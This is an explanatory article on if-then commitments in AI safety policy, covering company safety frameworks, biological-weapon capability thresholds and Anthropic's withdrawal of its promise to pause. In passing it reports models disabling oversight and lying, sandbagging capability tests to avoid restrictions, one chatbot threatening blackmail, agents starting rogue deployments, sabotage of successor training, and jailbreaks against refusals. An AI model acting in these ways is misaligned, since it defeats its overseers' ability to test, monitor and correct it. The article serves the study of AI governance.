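# If-then commitments in AI safety: fixing in advance what evaluation results will change

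## What is an if-then commitment, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer or a government states in advance what it will do if specified evidence about an AI system appears. The evidence usually comes from an evaluation, a test that the developer or an outside group runs on a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. The response is usually a safeguard that the developer must have ready before going further, such as better security or limits on who may use the model, but it can also be a halt in development. Since 2023, most of the leading AI companies have published safety policies based on such commitments, and a few governments have begun to turn parts of them into law.

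Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defined if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Under his definition, a developer whose model has capability X must have a set of safeguards, Y, in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay releasing the model to users, or delay development itself, until they are. Without the required delay, a company could find the capability, announce that it was working on safeguards, and release the model anyway.

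### A worked example

Karnofsky's main example is advice on chemical and biological weapons. Only a small share of people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and few of them would want to. A capable enough model could give expert help to anyone who asked, answering questions step by step and diagnosing mistakes from photographs of the work. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can also undo the refusal training.

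The commitment that Karnofsky builds against this risk has six parts. He does not number them, but they are easy to pick out:

- Trigger: the evidence that sets the response in motion. Here it is a capability. The model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky pins the terms down in his notes: the person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.
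- Test: the way of finding out whether a model meets the trigger.
- Response: the restriction or safeguard that follows. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot manage this must not deploy the model, or even keep it.
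- Deadline: the point by which the response must be ready. The safeguards have to exist by the time a model has the capability, so the developer must act on signs that the capability is near and not wait for proof that it has arrived.
- Judge: whoever decides that a model has met the trigger, and later that the safeguards are good enough. In 2024 the companies judged themselves, with some provision for informing their boards and hiring auditors. Karnofsky thought that the scheme would eventually need qualified outside auditors and the backing of regulation.
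- Exit condition: what the developer must show before the restriction lifts. In this example the restriction lasts until the developer can put the safeguards in place. The model does not have to lose the capability.

The test is the hard part to write. Ideally, researchers would give determined non-experts the model and some basic equipment, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and see whether they did better than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Participants could work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. A human expert could play the part of a future AI over a chat channel, which would show where novices get stuck. In the simplest substitute, testers quiz the model on biology and chemistry, and most of the tests in use when he wrote were of this sort. A quiz is informative mainly when the model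 fails it, because a model that cannot answer the questions would make a poor weapons adviser, but one that answers them all may still not make a good one.

As models improve, tests that are easy to run no longer give evidence that they are safe. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed preparing for this with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way to show that, so he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

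Results can also understate a model's abilities if the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or overstate them if it memorised similar tasks in training. Developers allow for some of this error with a buffer, setting the warning threshold below the level of capability that worries them. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could continue safely while the tests ran.

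### Agreeing on the response before the result

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI will become. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome of losing control of AI systems, while others consider such catastrophes implausible. Test results often fail to narrow this disagreement because people interpret them according to the views they already hold.

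Suppose a test finds that a model gives novices real help with several steps of growing a pathogen. People who were already worried will see a timely warning, while those who weren't will reply that the steps were in textbooks anyway, that the test was artificial, and that the novices would have failed in a real laboratory. Both reactions are reasonable, so people who disagreed about how large the risk is will now also disagree about what the result shows and what anyone should do about it.

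The second argument takes place once there is a result, when the developer has usually already paid for the training run. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A company that holds a finished model back for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. The people who must interpret an ambiguous result are therefore the ones who would lose most if they judged it alarming. Governments face a related difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

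An if-then commitment lets people argue about how to respond to an evaluation result before anyone knows the result, when less money is at stake. METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the early case for this in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), arguing that people who disagree about whether to halt AI development now could accept the same commitment. It gives supporters of a moratorium a halt if dangerous capabilities appear, and lets those who think it is too early to worry carry on if they don't. Karnofsky's primer makes a similar point about people who disagree over when a capability will arrive. Someone who expects it soon will expect the commitment to produce important safeguards soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive will expect the commitment to require little more than some tests, so both can support it without agreeing on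 the odds.

If-then commitments also help companies plan ahead. Strong security and reliable refusals can take years to build, and a company that has written down which protections it will need, and at what level of capability, can start hiring for that work.

How much of the second argument this removes depends on the wording. Karnofsky complained that the companies' thresholds of 2023 and 2024 left a lot of room for interpretation, with phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance". Under a threshold like that, the old dispute continues as one about whether the model has met the trigger. METR worried that the young science of evaluation might not produce tests that catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. If-then commitments also suit some risks badly. Karnofsky names those that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better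 than committing in advance. He also concedes that no such framework is likely to be cautious enough for people who believe the dangers are huge and imminent, some of whom would restrict development at once.

### Capability, propensity and transfer

The discussion so far has covered capabilities, or what a model can do. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish these from propensities, or what a model tends to do. For example, being able to find a security hole in a bank's software is a capability, while how often a model looks for one when its task does not call for it is a propensity. A model can have either without the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which would be less likely to succeed at persuasion despite its skill.

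Tendencies also have to be measured differently from abilities. More ability is better on most tasks, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak, like caution in a financial adviser. Romero and colleagues therefore give each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3. If nothing else affects the item, a system should succeed when its level of the tendency falls between the bounds and fail otherwise.

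The distinction matters for commitments because the intent comes from a different source in each case. In the weapons example, a human supplies it, so a developer mostly needs to know what the model can do. For loss of control, a capability test covers only the first of three conditions that Bengio and colleagues list as necessary: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that offers the opportunity.

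"Alignment evidence" is the broader term for anything that bears on whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, including tests of propensity, audits, and study of the model's internal workings. In one experiment in the report, researchers gave models a goal to pursue "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when the researchers confronted them. This is alignment evidence, but how much weight it deserves is debatable because the instruction came close to inviting the behaviour.

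The question of transfer is whether a finding about one model also holds for later, more capable models. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them. Nobody had intended that output, so in that sense the chatbot was misaligned. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear whether such instances foreshadow the more harmful behaviour that could contribute to a loss of control.

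Behaviour in present models, whether bad or good, may not carry over to later ones. Much of the bad behaviour comes from laboratory set-ups designed to draw it out, the models typically fail in basic ways or get caught, and developers may train the behaviour away in the next version. Good behaviour is also hard to confirm, because models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A later model that is better at telling tests from real use could pass a test its predecessor failed without being any safer. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

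Findings also have to be applied to models much more capable than the ones tested. According to the report, the length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a model released two years after a test would manage tasks roughly eleven times as long as the tested model could. Two people can accept every result in the report and still disagree about what a developer should do next, if one thinks present misbehaviour is an early form of something worse and the other thinks it is an artefact of immature technology.

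### From company policies to the Seoul summit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first company policy of this type, took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR published a general case for such policies, saying they should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR called these policies a first step that companies could take by themselves, and said that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. It suggested that for the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, a developer might commit to an indefinite pause until the science of protection caught up. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. DeepMind's first version listed triggers and possible safeguards but didn't specify which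 went together, so the company would choose its response case by case, after seeing the evaluation result.

The proposal reached a wider public through *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors wanted governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, with strict requirements if progress is fast and looser ones if it slows. Until such regulation was complete, they asked the major companies to lay out "if-then" commitments, which would state the specific safety measures the companies would take if they found specific "red-line" capabilities in their systems. The commitments were to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and regulators could draw on the best of them when setting standards for everyone.

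The same paper lists assessing alignment as a research problem. It says that developers need ways to assess the propensity of systems to use highly dangerous capabilities before training and deploying systems that have them. Tests of behaviour alone may fail, it adds, because an advanced system might act differently under evaluation. The if-then commitments the paper calls for depend only on capabilities.

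A day after the paper appeared, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In effect, they promised to write if-then commitments. Before the next summit, in France in early 2025, each would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and a process for responding to a breach. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company would choose its own triggers and tests, with input from governments and other "trusted actors" as appropriate, and would explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking on the company. Bengio welcomed the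 agreement in the announcement and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the framework they promised. That December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies.

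A note to the Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting or other relevant factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. A company could therefore have set a threshold for how its models behave. In February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues, surveying the frameworks for the *International AI Safety Report*, still described if-then commitments as protocols that take effect when models reach predefined capability thresholds.

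## What happened when models reached capability thresholds?

In 2025, Anthropic and then OpenAI released models that they could no longer show were below their thresholds for help with biological weapons. Both companies added the safeguards their policies called for. But in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if the safeguards for a later threshold were not ready in time.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

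Perrigo's *TIME* report *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the first real test of Anthropic's policy, which sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which meant that Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and protected its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

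Anthropic had already changed how it decided whether a model met a threshold of this kind. Its 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024, the company instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, or apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new risks. The change made it somewhat harder for outsiders to check the result, but it put the burden of proof on the developer, and that burden decided the outcome in 2025.

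The most direct test of Claude Opus 4 was a trial with novices. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold improvement. By Anthropic's own analysis, 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable and 5-fold or more would add significant risk, so the result was in the acceptable range. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of 13 points either way. Moving the two averages by that much in opposite directions gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both 2.8 and 5. Anthropic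 judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures.

The other tests with numerical lines gave mixed results:

| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
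| Virology questions with images | The average expert's score, 22.1% | Above the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Not achieved |
| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

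Only the first virology task gave a clear and informative result above the line. Opus 4 also beat the experts on the questions with images, but so did its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk at some steps towards a weapon, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic said it was unsure how gains on these tests translate into the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge.

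Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-4, whose threshold concerns help to state weapons programmes, but not the need for ASL-3. It called the activation of ASL-3 a precaution, but its policy required the stronger safeguards for any model that it could not place sufficiently far below the threshold. Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and after its release Anthropic decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next most advanced model, whatever the tests found. The safeguards were therefore in place before anyone had proof of the capability, as Karnofsky's design requires.

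The new safeguards on use mainly target universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to answer one dangerous question after another. Someone building a weapon would need help with many steps, so Anthropic did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of sarin. The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of answers, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless exchanges. Slower monitors check for jailbreaks afterwards, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting them. Organisations with legitimate work in the field can apply for exemptions. Testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes.

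The company put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people must approve any access to them. Limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems also make it harder to steal a file as large as a model unnoticed.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard days before it had to meet it. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued in its policy's changelog that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through a theft. That argument is reasonable, but a company that can redefine the response just before it is due has considerable control over how demanding its commitment is.

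### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and act on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk. A model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it activated the safeguards for High models.

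The test results were again mixed. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, although all of them beat the average human score of 40 percent. It corrected faulty laboratory protocols better than its predecessors, but not as well as the median PhD scientist. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse requests. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes for people with laboratory experience, but they also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

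OpenAI based its decision on the trend across models. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and each new one was only a little better than the last. Small improvements can add up to crossing a threshold even if none looks important alone, so the company acted before it could identify which one crossed it. Anthropic had worried about the same problem when it tested Opus 4, and declined to treat a score similar to the previous model's as strong evidence of safety. OpenAI then classed the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High too, again without definitive evidence.

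Both companies, then, acted because they could no longer rule out that their models met the threshold as written, though neither had shown that they did. Acting on that basis gets safeguards in place early, but "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for asking a competitor or a government to take on a large burden.

### How much the frameworks promised

Anthropic and OpenAI had two of the more specific policies in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies and gave these two the highest scores, though only 34 and 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the lowest score was 8 percent, for the Canadian company Cohere. These figures come from the study's 2026 revision. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, before it dropped the promise to pause.

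The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A score of 0 means a framework doesn't mention the matter, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. Companies scored higher for saying they "will" do something than for saying they "may consider" it. One researcher scored each criterion and two others checked the results for consistency.

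Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of each framework, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its score suggests. Their standard was also deliberately high, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The high standard only partly explains the low scores, because a framework that combined the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

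Companies got some of their lowest marks on the parts that an if-then commitment most needs. A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept, and without one it is hard to justify setting a trigger at one level of capability rather than another. Of the twelve companies, Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less on giving their triggers in numbers. No company scored more than 10 percent on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

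Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score, 50 percent, for promises to halt development if safeguards fall short. The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. Even xAI, one of the top four, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company to decide whether the risks meet that description and whether to act.

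Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and the changes lowered both companies' scores on several criteria. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of acceleration that would meet one of its thresholds, but its next version mentioned only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The new version also let the company justify a release by arguing that it would add little to the risk from competitors' models. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether they reflected lessons learned or a retreat.

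The timing of xAI's revision makes a retreat more plausible. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained numerical capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability, and in August it published a final framework without them. Because the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI did not break a commitment in force, but this is the clearest known case of a developer removing a capability threshold after its model exceeded it.

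### Anthropic withdraws the promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Karnofsky led the revision, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

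The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and to cover more uses with them, if a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Its industry recommendation for such a model is stricter and would probably require security that can stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, although it still promises to delay in some situations that depend on its competitors.

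In place of the old commitment, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals against which it will grade its own progress. The reports must cover models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks, and must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high. It had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade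 other companies and governments, but this had mostly not happened.

In 2025 Anthropic handled an uncertain result by assuming the worse case and adding safeguards. It could do this because it was able to meet the ASL-3 standard at what it called a reasonable cost. Ambiguity alone therefore does not explain why the promise to pause had to be dropped. The same rule is much more burdensome when a developer cannot put the required safeguards in place, since it must then stop just because it cannot rule the capability out.

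Anthropic expected to face that problem at higher thresholds. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The company had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time its models became that capable. It wrote that American policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal discussion of safety had gained little ground. It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

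Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because of the consequences it expected from keeping it, before it had to decide whether to pause over any model.

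Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, is that it gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had reached a threshold. The finding could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the people assessing the evidence had an interest in reading it as reassuring. A commitment made in advance is supposed to keep that interest from influencing the decision, but when the test is ambiguous, the interest can still influence the judgment of whether the trigger has been met.

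### Was it a broken promise?

Some critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and they think Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. A promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. If the company can withdraw the promise as that point approaches, outsiders have less reason to rely on whatever replaces it.

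One reply is that the promise was always conditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case it would also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund accept that this made all of the commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

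Anthropic also says, correctly, that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and it had revised the policy three times before. That is a good defence of changing a test or redrawing a threshold, as the earlier versions did, but a weaker one of removing the response that made the thresholds matter.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They agree with Anthropic that competition is a real problem, and they never thought the company was likely to pause. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last option because a company that relied on the exception would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other leading company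 explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Williams and Freund remain worried that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and pausing would have credibly warned everyone else. A report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies may also follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic also still largely assesses itself. It must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem of competition, it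 should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do, and Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better classifiers, and notes that some other companies have since adopted similar ones to guard against biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account, and it might have built some of these defences anyway. The record is still reasonably good evidence that a commitment can get safeguards built by a deadline when the burden on the company is manageable. We don't yet know whether a commitment can make a company pause, because Anthropic removed its promise to do so before it had to keep it.

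## Why do most triggers test what a model can do and not what it tends to do?

Developers define their triggers by capability mainly because a model's aims matter only if it can act on them. Joshua Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A model that cannot cause a given harm even when someone directs it to is safe in that respect, whatever goals its training has given it.

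A loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity, so a developer who can show that one is missing does not have to examine the other two. In 2023 capability was the obvious one to choose, because models still failed at most long tasks and nobody had a reliable way to determine a model's goals.

Capability also matters more than good behaviour if someone steals the model's weights. A thief can retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly, but would find it much harder to give a weak model the knowledge of an expert virologist.

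Capability tests are also easier to interpret. Success at a task is usually easy to define, and testers look for an upper bound on performance by adding better prompts, more tools and extra training until the score stops rising. If the model still fails, an ordinary user is unlikely to get more out of it. Propensity tests offer no comparable upper bound. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model may behave differently if it has memory, tools, a role to play or a reason to think it is being tested. Good behaviour in the settings tested therefore does not rule out bad behaviour in others.

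### Weak points in the argument

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Passing proves that the model has the ability, but a model can fail and still have it if the testers did not find a way to elicit it. To conclude from a failure that the model lacks the ability, a developer has to assume that the model performed as well as it could and that nobody will later find a much better method of eliciting the ability.

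The assumption that the model was trying is an assumption about what it tends to do, and it is wrong when models underperform to avoid restrictions. CSIS describes a case from research by OpenAI and Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, in which a model reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly on a chemistry test.

One defence is to train the model on the task and reward success, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that such tests deserve more trust than tests that only prompt the model. They could still mislead if a model were able to resist its own training. That was a remote worry for the models of 2023, so it was reasonable to assume they were trying to succeed. The inability argument depends on this assumption, which becomes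 harder to grant as models improve.

Abilities depend on the situation too. A model with access to a company's code and training runs can do damage that it could not do in a chat window. A capability threshold can also apply to models that aren't dangerous. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running without help. In October 2024 the company decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing.

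Some capabilities are hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect when AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet it. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The second route relies on a judgment about how fast the field would have moved without AI's help rather than a test of a model, so it has lost much of the clarity that made capability tests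 attractive.

### When inability no longer reassures

Once a model can cause the harm, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer must then stop, deny the model any opportunity to do damage, or find evidence that it will not try. In practice the change is gradual, because developers lose confidence in their tests before they have proof of the capability.

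Anthropic reached this stage with automated research. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, which was its threshold at the time. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. By August its best tests based on research tasks had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment. A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

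On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the newer threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. There is still some doubt about what the policy now requires, because several of its commitments apply to a *model* that crosses the threshold.

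METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates that whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is a separate question from whether it is safe. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If both judgments are right, the risk is low for some reason other than the models falling short of the threshold.

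Agents inside AI companies were also becoming capable enough to matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of misalignment risk from agents the companies used internally. One concern was a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very robust. An inability argument can still be made about such agents, but it now depends on whether they could keep a rogue deployment going once people started looking for it.

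Hubinger had proposed a way to prepare for this situation in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He supported capability tests as a start, but thought they would not be enough for models that could deceive their testers. He argued that developers should also have to show that they understand what their models are doing and why. The evidence could come from studying a model's internals, or from any other method that let the developer predict how the model would behave in new conditions. Later that year he defended Anthropic's policy on the grounds that developers could rely on capability thresholds at first, then switch to tests of understanding before models became too capable for the earlier tests to be safe.

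This proposal is attractive because a developer who could not explain a model's good behaviour would have to stop, even if nobody had seen the model do anything wrong. But it is hard to decide how much understanding is enough, and Hubinger acknowledged that nobody yet had a good measure of it. A strict standard would have stopped the development of every leading model, since no company could fully explain how its models worked, while a developer could meet a loose one with a persuasive account of a few internal mechanisms. No leading company has adopted his proposal as a requirement. They have adopted a weaker one, under which evidence about alignment becomes part of the argument for continuing once a model is capable enough.

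### The misalignment row in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic sets this out most fully. One row in its current policy's table of thresholds is headed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The trigger requires that people rely heavily on the AI systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets, and that the systems have at least a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

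Anthropic asks what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", whether somebody directed them deliberately or training did so by accident. The systems don't have to show any inclination to pursue the goal. The trigger therefore depends on capability and access, and alignment is considered only in the response.

In the near term, Anthropic is mainly concerned about AI systems that work inside AI companies. A system that helps train its successor could tamper with the training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. The damage might go unnoticed for years and need not look like an attack. Later, the same concern could apply to systems used in governments.

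At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. If the risk is only just plausible, the argument can be simple and depend mostly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several sorts of evidence:

- restrictions and code review that limit the opportunities for sabotage;
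- tests showing that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices;
- monitoring of how the company uses the models and what they do;
- evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

Only the last item is about propensity, and the other three could in principle carry the argument if it were weak.

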